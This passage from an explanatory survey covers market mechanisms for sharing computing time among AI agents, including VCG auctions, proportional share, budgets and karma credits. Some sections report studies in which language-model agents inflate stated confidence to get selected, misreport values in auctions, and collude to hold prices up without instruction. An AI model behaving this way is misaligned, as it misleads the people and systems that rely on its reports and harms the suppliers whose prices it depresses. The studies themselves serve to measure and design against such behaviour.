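An open network has no neutral auctioneer, so the bidders' own machines may have to pass on the bids and calculate the result. This gives bidders new ways to cheat. Suppose A's bid reaches the rest of the pool through C's computer, and C's software discards it. B then gets 6 hours and C gets 4, which fills the pool. C pays nothing, because its hours no longer appear to take time from any other bidder. C gains 8 by discarding the bid, even though it declared its own value honestly.

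In *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, Shneidman and Parkes (2004) call a system a faithful implementation if it is in participants' interest to report honestly, pass on messages as specified and do their part of the calculation correctly. They applied their proof technique to a mechanism for routing internet traffic between networks, where the machines that carry the traffic also work out the prices.

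A pool could move towards this by sending each bid along several routes and having several machines repeat each calculation. That would expose C's trick if at least one honest machine received A's bid. But exposure deters C only if the pool can penalize it, and the repeated calculations use computing time that the pool could otherwise share.

### Auctions for chains of services

Lovén and colleagues provide the most detailed application of VCG to agents and shared infrastructure. Their agents buy chains of services that depend on one another. In each round, agents report their tasks, values and deadlines, and the market mechanism selects which tasks to admit. Each admitted task uses capacity at every service it depends on. How these dependencies overlap determines whether a fast method can find the best set of tasks.

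Suppose three customers each want one task, from services 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and the tasks are worth 3, 5 and 4. Services 1 and 2 rely on server P, service 3 relies on server Q, and each server can support one task. The market can use a greedy rule, which repeatedly admits the most valuable remaining task that fits. Here it admits the tasks worth 5 and 4, for a total of 9, the highest possible.

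Now suppose service 2 needs both P and Q. The greedy rule admits service 2's task, worth 5, which fills both servers. The best choice is to admit the other two tasks, worth 7 together. Under VCG payments, the customer of service 2 would pay 7 for a task worth 5, so the customer would do better to understate the task's value and lose.

In the first case the dependencies are nested. For any two servers, either every service that relies on one also relies on the other, or no service relies on both. In the second case they cross, because service 2 belongs to both groups while services 1 and 3 each belong to only one. Lovén and colleagues show that nested dependencies always allow exact, truthful allocation with the fast rule. Supply chains have nested dependencies if they are tree-shaped or built only by placing stages one after another or side by side.

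They tested the idea in 32,020 simulated runs. The main comparison used eight services with the same capacities, connected either as a tree or as that tree plus one link that created a crossing. With 90 agents and demand about a third above capacity, the greedy rule missed the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds on the crossing network and, as the theory requires, in none on the tree. Even the worst of 2,000 rounds reached 95.3% of the best total.

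The gains from lying were larger. At 20 combinations of population and capacity, the researchers let one agent at a time choose from a set of false reports. On the tree, no lie brought a gain. On the crossing network, lying helped at all 13 combinations where the greedy rule sometimes missed the optimum, and at none of the other 7. With 90 agents at full capacity, the best lie gained 0.151 on average and 0.364 at most. An admitted task on that network was worth about 0.64 on average, so some agents could gain more than half the value of a typical task.

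These results show that combining VCG payments with a fast but inexact allocation rule is dangerous. A market with one crossing could still be truthful, because it is small enough to set allocations and payments using the true optimum, which the researchers calculated in every round for comparison. In large networks with many crossings, finding the optimum may take too long.

Rules about data or spending can also create crossings. When the researchers gave two services in different organisations a joint budget, the greedy rule on the tree began to miss the optimum in 14.4% of rounds. Splitting the budget between the organisations solved this, but the market admitted about 10 fewer tasks per round.

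### Integrators and their limits

The proposed remedy for crossings is an integrator, an intermediary that manages a group of interdependent services and sells them as one package with a single stated capacity. In the city's traffic system, one integrator could turn camera footage into data that is allowed to leave the city's systems, and a second could run the AI model in the cloud. Agents would buy one complete service, and its capacity would equal that of the integrator with the smaller capacity.

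Where dependencies cross, the integrator has to offer only as much capacity as it can deliver for any mix of tasks. In the simulation, this restored exact allocation of the offered capacity, but the market admitted about a fifth fewer tasks. Typical delays fell by 17%, mostly because there was less work.

If an integrator overstates its capacity, the market can admit more tasks than the network can deliver. In one test, the market admitted 67 tasks per round to a network that could deliver only 50. Lovén and colleagues assume that integrators are honest, and they leave open how to stop an integrator from lying about its capacity or an auctioneer from cheating. A federation could write rules against both, but an open network has nobody to enforce them.

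For most of their runs, the researchers used a different market instead of VCG. It raised the prices of overloaded services in steps, then gave priority to the tasks with the highest declared surplus. Agents could manipulate this market even on the tree, usually by overstating their values by 10–30%. Lying there benefited them in 4% of runs at full capacity and in 94% at a tenth of that capacity.

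Simple posted prices, which require no reports of value, did nearly as well. At high load, fixed prices roughly matched the adjustable market, and prices that followed demand beat it in four of six settings. At medium load, the market was better in all six, but by small margins. All these comparisons assumed honest reports, an assumption that favoured the market.

Nobody has deployed the system. In one test, a single computer imitating several sites replayed agents' recorded work and missed nearly every deadline, while the simulator missed the deadline for one task in 150. The simulations are therefore better evidence about when lying benefits an agent than about how fast a real market would be.

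### IEMAS: truthful buyers and trusted sellers

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies VCG to a simpler problem with no chains of services. Clients send requests to AI models run by different providers, and a central program called a proxy hub decides which provider handles each request. The hub predicts the quality, delay and cost of every possible pairing. It then finds the best matching exactly, which is feasible because each request needs only one provider.

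A client pays the provider's cost plus the net value of whatever its request displaces. Suppose a request is worth 10 to the client, costs 4 to run, and displaces another request with a net value of 2. The client pays 4 + 2 = 6 and gains 4. The provider receives its cost of 4, and the hub keeps the other 2 or uses it to reward providers for staying.

Liu and colleagues call this a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both submit prices, but they prove truthfulness only for the buyers. They assume that providers report their costs honestly because the hub can calculate those costs from token counts and listed prices. This assumption lets IEMAS avoid the impossibility theorem. It may be reasonable for companies with published prices, but the hub can't use token counts to calculate what a household gives up by lending its gaming PC. Participants must also trust the hub as an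 intermediary, so the design suits a federation better than an open network.

IEMAS is efficient partly because a provider that has just handled a conversation can reuse its intermediate results for the next message, which the hub counts as a lower cost. In tests with multi-turn conversations, IEMAS reused 80.2% of these intermediate results, compared with 53.1% for the best alternative.

The paper claims a 35% cost reduction on the same test, from 10.5 to 6.9 per request. But one rival in its results cost 9.5, and the saving over that rival is 27%. On a second dataset, one rival was slightly cheaper than IEMAS. None of the rivals accounted for reusable results in the same way, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of smarter routing from that of truthful payments.

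The researchers tested the payments separately, using scripted bidders that bid honestly, always too high, always too low, or at random. Over 100 rounds, the honest bidders earned the most. This confirms the arithmetic behind the payments, but because the bidders followed scripts, the test couldn't show how an AI model would choose to bid.

### Whether AI agents bid truthfully

A truthful mechanism makes honesty the best strategy, but an agent still has to recognise this. The simplest test of whether it does is a single-item auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This is the single-item case of VCG, and a bidder's best strategy is always to bid exactly what the item is worth to them.

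*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested such auctions with three bidders and random values from $0 to $49. Four older models bid too little on average, by amounts ranging from $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. Some bids were $10–20 away from the true value.

The same models did better when the price rose in small steps and they only had to say whether they would stay or leave. Gemma's average error fell from $5.30 to $0.30, and GPT-4o's from $3.30 to $0.50. In this format a bidder doesn't have to imagine what the others might have bid. While the price is below the bidder's value, leaving earns nothing and staying can still lead to a profit.

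Written help that laid out the possible outcomes roughly halved the errors, but prompts to think about the other participants' beliefs generally made decisions worse. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made mistakes, and report that more capable ones were already close to truthful.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons before answering, also bid almost as theory predicts in these auctions. Most of the models that made errors bid too little, whereas people tend to bid too much, so a designer can't rely on experience with human bidders to predict which way an agent will err.

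*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) compares two models under identical rules, with 30 trials each. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 every time, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The item still went to the right bidder in all 60 trials. Small errors often leave the ranking of bids unchanged. In the ten-hour pool, A could declare anything above 3 without affecting the allocation, but declaring 2.5 would reduce the total from 44 to 38. Llama 4 Scout's perfect score is also weak evidence of reasoning, since a model could achieve it by repeating the number in its instructions.

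*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG can't work for language-model agents. VCG assumes that each participant has one fixed set of values, but a language model's preferences can change with the wording of its prompt. The paper's proof constructs cases in which this makes truthful reporting the wrong choice. The objection is serious if the model's own preferences are the ones that matter. If the agent is bidding for a person who places a stable value on the job, VCG's incentives still apply to that person, and the model's sensitivity to wording causes errors in the bids.

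### When confidence decides who gets selected

Agents may report something other than a price. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that selects agents by their stated confidence. Six agents each produced a result for a web search, and the system forwarded the two results with the highest stated confidence. A pool could use the same rule to decide which agents' unfinished work should get more computing time.

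The researchers kept each agent's result and evidence fixed and asked it to state its confidence again under different rewards. When agents were rewarded for being selected, their stated confidence was 0.218 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than under a neutral request. As many as 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Because the prompts spelled out the rewards, the experiment shows that the models respond to an incentive to exaggerate, but not how often they would look for one unprompted.

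A penalty for inaccuracy reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. The penalty grew with the square of the exaggeration, so small exaggerations were penalized very little. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 50% chance of being right but must claim 60% to be selected. The expected penalty is 0.1² = 0.01, so the agent benefits from exaggerating if selection is worth more than that.

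Zhou and colleagues designed an audited scoring rule to remove this gain. It combines four payments:

- a deduction equal to the benefit of being selected
- a reward for useful results, based on random checks
- a VCG charge for displacing other agents
- a score for accurate confidence

They tested the rule only with agents that had a tool for calculating the expected payoff of each possible report, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 0.218. Under the simple accuracy penalty, these agents' reports differed from their original beliefs by 0.325 on average, and 75.3% crossed the cutoff. Audited scoring reduced the average difference to 0.014 and the share that crossed the cutoff to 0.8%.

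A simpler rule with only the deduction and the accuracy score did about as well. It reduced the difference to 0.007 and the crossings to 2.1%, and it selected exactly the right agents in 92.5% of cases, compared with 85.5% under audited scoring. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require the VCG charge or the reward for useful results. Those two components helped when the payoff calculations contained errors, because they increased the penalty for harmful exaggerations.

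The tool seems to have made the simple penalty less effective. Agents under that penalty differed from their original beliefs by 0.325 with the tool and 0.225 without it. Better calculation may help agents exploit a flawed rule as well as follow a sound one.

If the system audits only 10% of results, it has to multiply each audited payment by ten to keep the average right. In the web-search test, this made payments about 15 times as variable as with full checking, and more than half of the rounds had no audit. The audited agent must also be unable to sway the verdict, for example by writing persuasively for an AI judge. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) states the general principle that paid advice may influence a decision but shouldn't influence the standard that determines the adviser's payment.

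Audited scoring also requires knowing what selection is worth to each agent. When the estimate of that value was off by 5%, audited scoring selected exactly the right agents only 46.5% of the time, compared with about 15% for the simpler rule. The value is known when a platform pays a fixed bonus, but not in the household pool, where the auction is held to find out what winning GPU-hours is worth to each agent.

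## Spot markets and budgets for computing time

A spot market sells computing time for immediate use at a price set by current demand. Unlike a VCG auction, it works without computing the exact best allocation, and agents only have to decide how much to bid. But agents can gain by bidding less than the time is worth to them, so some hours don't go to the agent that values them most.

### From auctions to shares

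In the 1960s, people bought blocks of time on a single-user computer, the PDP-1, in a futures market run by hand. In 1988, Mark Miller and K. Eric Drexler proposed that programs should do the trading themselves. Their paper *Markets and Computation* argues that prices can combine the local decisions of many separate parties into sensible behaviour overall. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, works out how programs could buy processor time and storage.

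A program that is waiting for a processor can't run, so it can't raise its bid, and it will wait forever if the price stays above that bid. Drexler and Miller therefore had the auction house raise waiting bids automatically, at a steady rate. Suppose processor time sells for 6 credits a slice, and a program enters with a bid of 2 that rises by 1 a minute. After a little over four minutes, it has the highest bid and pays the second-highest. Rising bids guarantee every program a turn only if the price has a ceiling. Drexler and Miller expected one because high prices would lead owners to add processors.

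They proposed charging rent for storage. A program that can't pay loses its space, which clears away data that nobody values enough to keep. In a household pool, rent would eventually remove the files of an agent whose principal had closed the laptop for good, without anyone having to find out what had happened.

*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) describes a working market for computing time on networked office workstations. Each idle machine auctioned its next slice of time, usually a minute long, by sealed bid, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. The winner had the machine to itself and could keep it for another slice by paying the going price. A winner that couldn't pay had to stop and couldn't move its unfinished work to another machine.

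On up to nine machines, Spawn delivered about 90% of the computing they could have done without it. In a test on six machines, a new job arrived with 70% of all the income in the system. It won its first time slice after about two and a half minutes and held roughly 60% of the machines until its money ran out. Income therefore worked as a priority without any central ranking. However, an urgent job had to wait for a slice to end, whereas Google's Borg could have evicted running work immediately.

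The auctions produced unstable prices. Waldspurger and colleagues modelled a single machine with three bidders who received $1, $2 and $3 per round and saved whatever they didn't spend. The price kept swinging between $3 and $8 and averaged $6, the sum of the three incomes. Over time the bidders won time slices in a ratio of 3.43 to 2 to 1, fairly close to the 3 to 2 to 1 ratio of their incomes. The team concluded that a machine's time could be divided in proportion to the bidders' incomes without an auction.

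### Proportional share in Tycoon

Lai, Rasmusson and colleagues, in *Tycoon*, built a market on this rule at HP Labs. If R is the amount of a resource and b(i) is the bid of user i, then user i receives

r(i) = R × b(i) ÷ (the sum of all bids).

A bid in Tycoon is a sum of credits and the number of seconds over which to spend it. Each machine recalculates the shares every ten seconds, and a user who consumes only half of a share pays only half of the bid. In one test, a user had bid $10 per machine over 30,000 seconds and was getting about a fifth of each machine. When a film-rendering job fell behind, the user cut the period to 300 seconds, which raised the bid a hundredfold, and frames began finishing faster about 20 seconds later. Agents that can't forecast their needs benefit from this system because they can bid more as a deadline approaches.

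The user sets a total budget, and a software agent divides it among machines. Suppose two machines are equally useful, other users bid 1 on the first and 4 on the second, and the budget is 4. The best plan is to bid 2 on each, which gives two thirds of the first machine and one third of the second. Bidding all 4 on the first machine would give only four fifths of one machine.

Even users who never adjust their bids have a reason to limit their use. In another test, a user ran a job continuously for 400 seconds, and then an equally funded user arrived. The newcomer got about three quarters of the cluster because it still had all its money. The prototype ran on about 20 computers in California and England and managed only processor time, so it provides little evidence about memory, which is harder to divide.

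### What strategic bidders do to the total

Proportional share isn't truthful. As Lai and colleagues point out, a user with no competitors would bid almost nothing and still get the whole machine. If credits are worth keeping, a user with competitors should usually bid less than its full valuation too, though Lai and colleagues thought it should bid the full amount.

Consider a bidder in the ten-hour pool whose hours are worth v each. If it bids b and the others bid Y in total, its gain is

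10v × b ÷ (b + Y) − b.

One more credit adds 10v × Y ÷ (b + Y)² to the value of its hours, so the bidder stops when this equals 1. Let s be the bidder's share of the pool and p the price per hour, which is the sum of all bids divided by ten. The condition then becomes

v × (1 − s) = p.

The factor 1 − s appears because a higher bid also raises the price of the hours the bidder already has. This affects a large bidder more than a small one, so the large bidder limits its bid more.

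If A, B and C have values of 5, 3 and 2, their shares at price p are 1 − p/5, 1 − p/3 and 1 − p/2. The shares must add up to 1, so p is 1.94.

| Agent | Hours | Value of the hours | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.13 | 30.65 | 11.86 | 18.78 |
| B | 3.55 | 10.65 | 6.87 | 3.78 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

The total value is 41.9, or 95% of the maximum of 44. If the agents had ignored their own effect on the price, the price would have risen to 3 and the total value would have reached 44. Unlike an equal split, this rule gives an agent no reason to appear under two names, because only the sum of its bids matters.

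Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, proved that the total value at equilibrium in such a market is at least 75% of the best possible. The worst case has one large bidder and many tiny ones. Suppose they compete for 10 hours, each worth 4 to the large bidder and 2 to the others. Each tiny bidder barely affects the price, so together they bid it up to 2. The large bidder stops when 4 × (1 − s) = 2, where s is its share of the pool, so it gets half the hours. The total value is 5 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 30, compared with 40 if the large bidder had everything.

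The proof assumes that at least two users bid, that they measure value in money and can pay what they wish to bid, and that each extra unit of capacity is worth no more than the one before it. The last assumption often fails for AI models. If two agents each need 24 GB for a model and bid equally for a machine with 40 GB, each gets 20 GB, neither model loads, and the total value is zero. Johari and Tsitsiklis extend the 75% bound to users who bid separately for several resources, but they make the same assumption. The bound also applies only at equilibrium, which agents that come and go every few minutes may never reach.

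### When researchers had to bid

Researchers used two computing auctions, Bellagio and Mirage, for real work in the mid-2000s. Bellagio allocated time on PlanetLab, a worldwide collection of machines that institutions contributed for network experiments. Mirage allocated a testbed of 148 wireless sensors at an Intel laboratory in Berkeley. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* reports early experience with both.

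*Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) describes four months of Mirage, during which eleven research projects received about 312,000 sensor-hours. Some users quickly learned to exploit the system. Users could see the outstanding bids at first, so some bid almost nothing when demand was low, and others started low and raised their bids until they won.

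One user found a cleverer trick, which relied on many projects wanting all 97 sensors of one type at once. The user split a request for the 97 into several bids and put a high price on only one. That bid won a few sensors, so nobody else could have all 97, and the user's low bids then won the rest. One of the team's repairs, hiding outstanding bids, makes underbidding riskier but doesn't prevent this trick, because users can learn from past auctions how many sensors others usually want.

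Bellagio had a different problem because PlanetLab already gave every experiment a free share of its machines. Researchers had reason to bid only if they wanted something better than that share.

Several of the people behind these systems also explained why such markets hadn't caught on. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, a paper from 2005, expected the main difficulties to lie in understanding and using markets rather than in the details of auction design. They named these obstacles:

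- A community has to state openly what it wants, such as the highest total value or help for small projects.
- Sellers have to divide machines into pieces that make sense on their own. Memory is useless without some processor time.
- Buyers have to predict what their jobs will need, often well before the jobs run.
- Credits run out, pile up unspent, or lose value when each new user arrives with a fresh grant.
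- Users have to put a number on things like four hours of computing a week before a conference deadline, and then enter it in a bidding interface.

AI agents remove most of the effort of bidding for computing time. An agent can check prices every ten seconds and compare hundreds of combinations of machines, which no researcher would do for an overnight job. It can also record what its earlier jobs used. The needs of new tasks are still hard to forecast, but a market like Tycoon lets an agent adjust its bids as a task runs.

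The agent still can't know what the finished work is worth unless its principal gives it some idea. It also can't decide for a group of neighbours whether urgent work should take priority over small projects. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* attributes the shortage of working systems to designers' doubts about whether the economic approach is of any use to them, and faster bidding doesn't resolve those doubts.

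### Where agents can buy computing time now

Several marketplaces now sell computing from many independent suppliers and pay them partly in tokens they can trade for money. On Akash, a customer describes a job, suppliers bid to run it, and the customer chooses one, much as in Smith's contract net. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, collects figures for some of the larger networks.

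| Network | Reported activity | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Bittensor | $43 million in revenue, first quarter of 2026 | Chutes, its leading sub-network, paid suppliers 20–40 times as much in tokens as it earned from customers |
| Akash | about $1 million in lease revenue, first quarter of 2025 | revenue in dollars fell in the following quarters, partly because the token lost value |
| io.net | 327,000 registered devices | 2,000–7,000 active on a typical day; fake sign-ups in 2024 inflated the registrations |

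Wu had to piece together the subsidy ratios from the networks' own dashboards and analysts' reports, and no independent body checks how much of the claimed capacity is real. Still, the figures are good enough to show that these markets are small. Hut 8, a bitcoin mining company, leased one campus in Louisiana for AI computing for $7 billion over 15 years. That averages about $117 million a quarter, nearly three times the whole Bittensor network's quarterly revenue. Most AI computing is still sold through long contracts between large companies.

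The subsidies also make prices hard to interpret. A supplier on Chutes that receives $20 in tokens for every dollar from customers can charge far less than its costs. If the tokens lost their value, the price would have to rise or suppliers would leave. Wu compares this to the early years of cloud computing, when Amazon, Microsoft and Google subsidised growth, and leaves open whether customers' payments will replace the subsidy. Bittensor halved its daily issue of tokens in December 2025, which narrows the gap between subsidies and revenue only if customers keep paying.

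Agents can increasingly pay for such services without a person approving each purchase. Coinbase's x402 protocol, released in 2025, lets a web server answer a request with a price. The agent resends the request with a signed payment, and the server checks the payment and delivers the result. In principle an agent could buy one call to a model or one minute of GPU time this way, without opening an account. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, adds signed mandates that record what the principal has allowed the agent to buy.

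Wu reports that agents on blockchains mostly pay in stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, because they need predictable prices. Stablecoins remove one of the obstacles that Shneidman and colleagues described, since sellers can spend the proceeds anywhere. But nobody can reverse an agent's mistaken blockchain payment, so the principal has to set limits in advance. Most of these agents have spending limits and lists of approved actions.

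### What a budget controls

A spending limit also limits computing. If GPU time costs 50 cents an hour and an agent may spend $5 a day, it can use at most ten GPU-hours a day, even if it keeps repeating a failed step. *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* made the same argument for programs that move from host to host. The programs would buy resources with a scarce currency, so their limited funds would limit how badly they could clog a host.

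An agent's spending limit has to cover everything the agent starts. If an agent with a limit of 12 credits launches 40 helpers, and each helper gets its own limit of 12, the helpers can spend 480 in total. Spawn prevented this by having each program fund its subtasks from its own income. A program could divide its money among them as it liked but couldn't create more, so the 40 helpers would have shared 12 credits.

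A budget limits what an agent can spend but doesn't measure what the job is worth. Tycoon's basic bidding method spends the whole budget even when prices are high and waiting would be wiser. Lai and colleagues therefore suggest also setting a minimum benefit that each further credit must bring, so that an agent can leave part of its budget unspent when demand is high.

A budget can also run out before a job is finished. Suppose B has 12 credits for a six-hour job, and the price is 1.94 credits an hour for the first three hours and 3 after that. B can afford only about five hours. If the job saves its progress, B can finish it another night, but otherwise the 12 credits are wasted.

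### Wealth, unstable prices and collusion

Markets that use real money favour people who have more of it. Suppose A's hours are still worth 5 each, but its principal can spend only 5 credits tonight. If B and C still bid in their own interest, A gets 3.17 hours, B 4.73 and C 2.10, and the total value falls from 41.9 to 34.2. If A could spend only 1 credit, the total would be 28, or 64% of the maximum possible. That is below Johari and Tsitsiklis's 75% because their proof assumes that bidders can pay whatever they choose to bid.

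Shneidman and colleagues reply that research grants already let some groups buy more computing than others, and that users need some way to express differences in value if a community wants scarce machines to go where they are worth most. This is a fair defence of a market among funded laboratories, but a weaker one when the users are neighbours with very different incomes. A pool can instead give everyone an equal budget of credits, or keep some hours out of the market.

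Unstable prices are easier to deal with. Some movement is useful, because a high price gives agents with flexible deadlines a reason to wait. It becomes a problem when many agents react to the same price in the same way and all rush to the cheapest machine, much as the GPT agents did on the two roads. Waldspurger and colleagues raised this concern in 1992, noting that people's varied opinions may steady human markets, while programs may be more alike and can react far faster.

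Proportional share helps keep prices stable because a small change in one bid changes the price only slightly. A seller can also post a price and adjust it slowly. Amazon began selling spare cloud capacity through bidding in 2009, and in 2017 it switched to prices that follow longer-term supply and demand. Lovén and colleagues show that some networks with crossing dependencies have prices at which supply matches demand, even though a fast auction there may reward lying.

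Bidding agents might also agree to keep prices down. If A, B and C all cut their bids to a tenth, they get the same hours as before but pay 1.94 credits in total instead of 19.4. The households that supply the machines may then be unable to cover their electricity costs and may withdraw them. The agreement is fragile if the agents meet only once. With the others bidding so little, A could take all 7 of the hours it wants for 1.75 credits, raising its gain from 29.5 to 33.3. If the agents meet every night, the others can punish A by bidding normally again.

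Spawn let a program list related tasks as friendly so that their bids didn't raise each other's prices. This is harmless within one job, but if two principals listed each other's tasks and nobody else was bidding, they would get the machine for free.

Language models can collude without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their prompts affected how high the prices went. The researchers found similar behaviour in simulated auctions. GPT-4 is now an old model, but Agrawal and colleagues reported related results for other models in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025). Their simulated sellers colluded more when they could message one another,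 and some models colluded more readily than others.

Both studies used small simulated markets. Sellers in a pool with hundreds of independent hosts would find it harder to keep prices high, but a few agents that bid for the same machine every night are closer to the conditions studied. Tycoon publishes only the total spent on each machine so that users can't see one another's bids, but in a group of three, an agent can easily guess which of the others has bid more than they agreed. Hosts can protect themselves better with a minimum price. If the households refuse to sell an hour for less than 1 credit, A, B and C have to pay at least 10 credits for the night, whatever they agree among themselves.

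## Priority without money: reciprocity and credits

A minimum price protects hosts but doesn't help a household with little to spend. A pool can work without money if its members have another reason to lend machines and let one another's urgent work go first. The simplest reason is reciprocity, in which people help those who help them. File-sharing networks tested reciprocity among millions of strangers.

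### Free-riding and tit-for-tat

Gnutella was an early file-sharing network whose users could download from one another's computers without offering anything in return. Economists call it free-riding when people use a shared resource without contributing to it. *Free riding on Gnutella* (Adar and Huberman, 2000) sampled the network's traffic for 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared no files, while the top 1% of sharing computers returned nearly half of all responses. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) found that the network's overall performance was getting worse.

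BitTorrent gives its users a reason to contribute. It cuts a file into pieces, and the people downloading the file send one another the pieces they already have. Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, describes the rule by which each user's program, or client, decides whom to help:

1. The client measures how fast each peer has been sending it data over about the last 20 seconds.
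2. It uploads to a fixed number of peers, normally four, and favours those that send the fastest.
3. It refuses to upload to the others for now, and reconsiders every ten seconds.
4. It also uploads to one peer regardless of what that peer has sent, and picks a new one every 30 seconds.

This is a form of tit-for-tat. The free place lets newcomers get their first pieces and lets the client discover faster partners. Clients don't keep long-term accounts. Earlier versions considered long-term totals, but Cohen found that this worked poorly because the value of bandwidth changes so quickly. Tit-for-tat also gives users no reason to keep uploading once they have the whole file, and many disconnected at that point.

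The standard client divides its upload capacity equally among the peers it has chosen, so a fast client often sends more than it needs to. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, calculated that a client sending each peer 100 kilobytes per second could cut that rate to 15 and lose only about 1% of its chance of getting data back. They built the BitTyrant client to exploit this. BitTyrant sends a peer 10% less after the peer has returned data for three rounds, and raises its estimate of what the peer requires by 20% if the peer fails to return data. It ranks peers by how much they send for each unit they receive, and works down the list until it has used all its upload capacity.

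On 114 real groups of downloaders, BitTyrant was 1.72 times as fast as a standard client in the median case, and at least twice as fast in a quarter of cases. Much of the gain came from other users giving more bandwidth than they needed to. If everyone switched to BitTyrant, average downloads could become slower than with the standard client. *BitTorrent is an Auction* proposes a fix in which each client divides its bandwidth among others in proportion to what they give it, much as Tycoon divides a machine among bidders. Within the paper's model, a user can't gain by departing from this rule.

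### Why agents can rarely swap directly

Tit-for-tat suits BitTorrent because everyone in a group wants the same file at the same time, and each person soon has pieces that others lack. Agents that share computers are seldom in this position. If A and B both need a GPU tonight, they gain nothing by swapping GPUs. They can trade if A needs B's GPU and B needs A's fast connection. But if each need arises on one night in ten, independently of the other, both arise on the same night only about once in a hundred nights.

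Member A could help member B tonight in return for a favour later. In a large pool, though, A may next need a machine that belongs to C, who owes A nothing. Credits solve this because every member accepts them. Members can spend credits only on priority or resources inside the pool and can't exchange them for money.

### Two agents and one slot a night

Suppose a pool has one slot a night for two nights. Agent A values the first night's slot at 9 and the second at 1, while agent B values them at 2 and 8. Tossing a coin for each slot gives an expected value of 5.5 on the first night and 4.5 on the second. Taking turns gives a total of 17 if A goes first and 3 if B does.

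Now each agent gets 10 credits. The highest bid wins the slot, and the winner loses the credits it bid. A can bid all 10 on the first night, and B can save all 10 for the second, so neither can be outbid on the night it values more. Neither has a good reason to compete for the other night, so A takes the first slot and B the second.

A sale for money could turn out differently. If A's principal is rich and would pay ten times as much as B's for each point of value, A bids up to 90 and 10 for the two nights, B bids up to 2 and 8, and A wins both.

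| Rule | First night | Second night | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 5.5 expected | 4.5 expected | 10 expected |
| Money, with a much richer principal behind A | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Equal credits | 9 | 8 | 17 |

Credits make each agent compare its own nights, but they can't show that one agent's work matters more than another's. If the two nights were worth 900 and 100 to A, giving A both would produce the best total, 1,000. Equal credits would still give each agent one night, for a total of 908.

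That counts as a loss only if someone can compare urgency between people. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) propose judging allocations by Nash welfare, which multiplies users' long-run benefits instead of adding them. Giving each user one night scores 900 × 8 = 7,200, while giving A both nights scores zero because the other user gets nothing. Measuring one person's benefit in different units doesn't change which allocation scores highest.

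Credits help only if users have a reason to save them. If the ten-hour pool existed for only one night and divided its hours in proportion to credits spent, A, B and C would each spend everything they had. With equal budgets, the result would be no better than an equal split. Elokda and colleagues connect this problem to Aanund Hylland's 1980 theorem about single decisions with at least three possible outcomes and no money. If a rule for such a decision gives users no reason to misreport their preferences and never misses an improvement that would hurt nobody, it must amount to picking a user at random and giving that user its favourite outcome.

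### Karma: paying those who wait

In the two-night example, the winner's bid disappears. Karma schemes pass it on to other users, so an agent earns priority by waiting. Suppose A, B and C have 12 credits each and the two losers split the winner's bid equally. A wins the first night with a bid of 6, which leaves A with 6 credits and B and C with 15 each. B wins the second night with a bid of 8. The balances are then 10, 7 and 19, which still total 36, and C is in the strongest position because it has waited twice.

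*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) models a large population in which random pairs of agents repeatedly compete for a resource. The winner gives karma either to the loser or to the whole population. In the main example, agents usually had an urgency of 1 and occasionally 10, and could often predict their urgent days.

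The researchers compared karma with a coin toss and with an all-knowing planner that always chose the more urgent agent. They report near-optimal efficiency across a wide range of settings, as long as agents care enough about the future. These results describe agents at a calculated equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The researchers proved that such an equilibrium exists, but left open whether it is the only one and whether agents that learn from experience would reach it. Bidding well is also hard, because the best bid depends on the agent's balance and expected future needs as well as its current urgency.

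*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), an experimental study, reports that few people use karma schemes yet. The nearest real example is a system in which American food banks bid for donated food with "shares" instead of money. Credit schemes without karma's rule that spent credits go to the other participants are more widely used, and *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) cites university course places and cloud computing platforms as successful uses.

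### How close credits come to the best total

Some of the strongest guarantees come from converting an auction that uses money into one that uses credits. The designer estimates how much each agent would spend over all the rounds and gives it that many credits at the start. Each round then runs like the original auction, except that winners spend credits instead of money. With enough rounds, the average loss compared with the original auction becomes very small.

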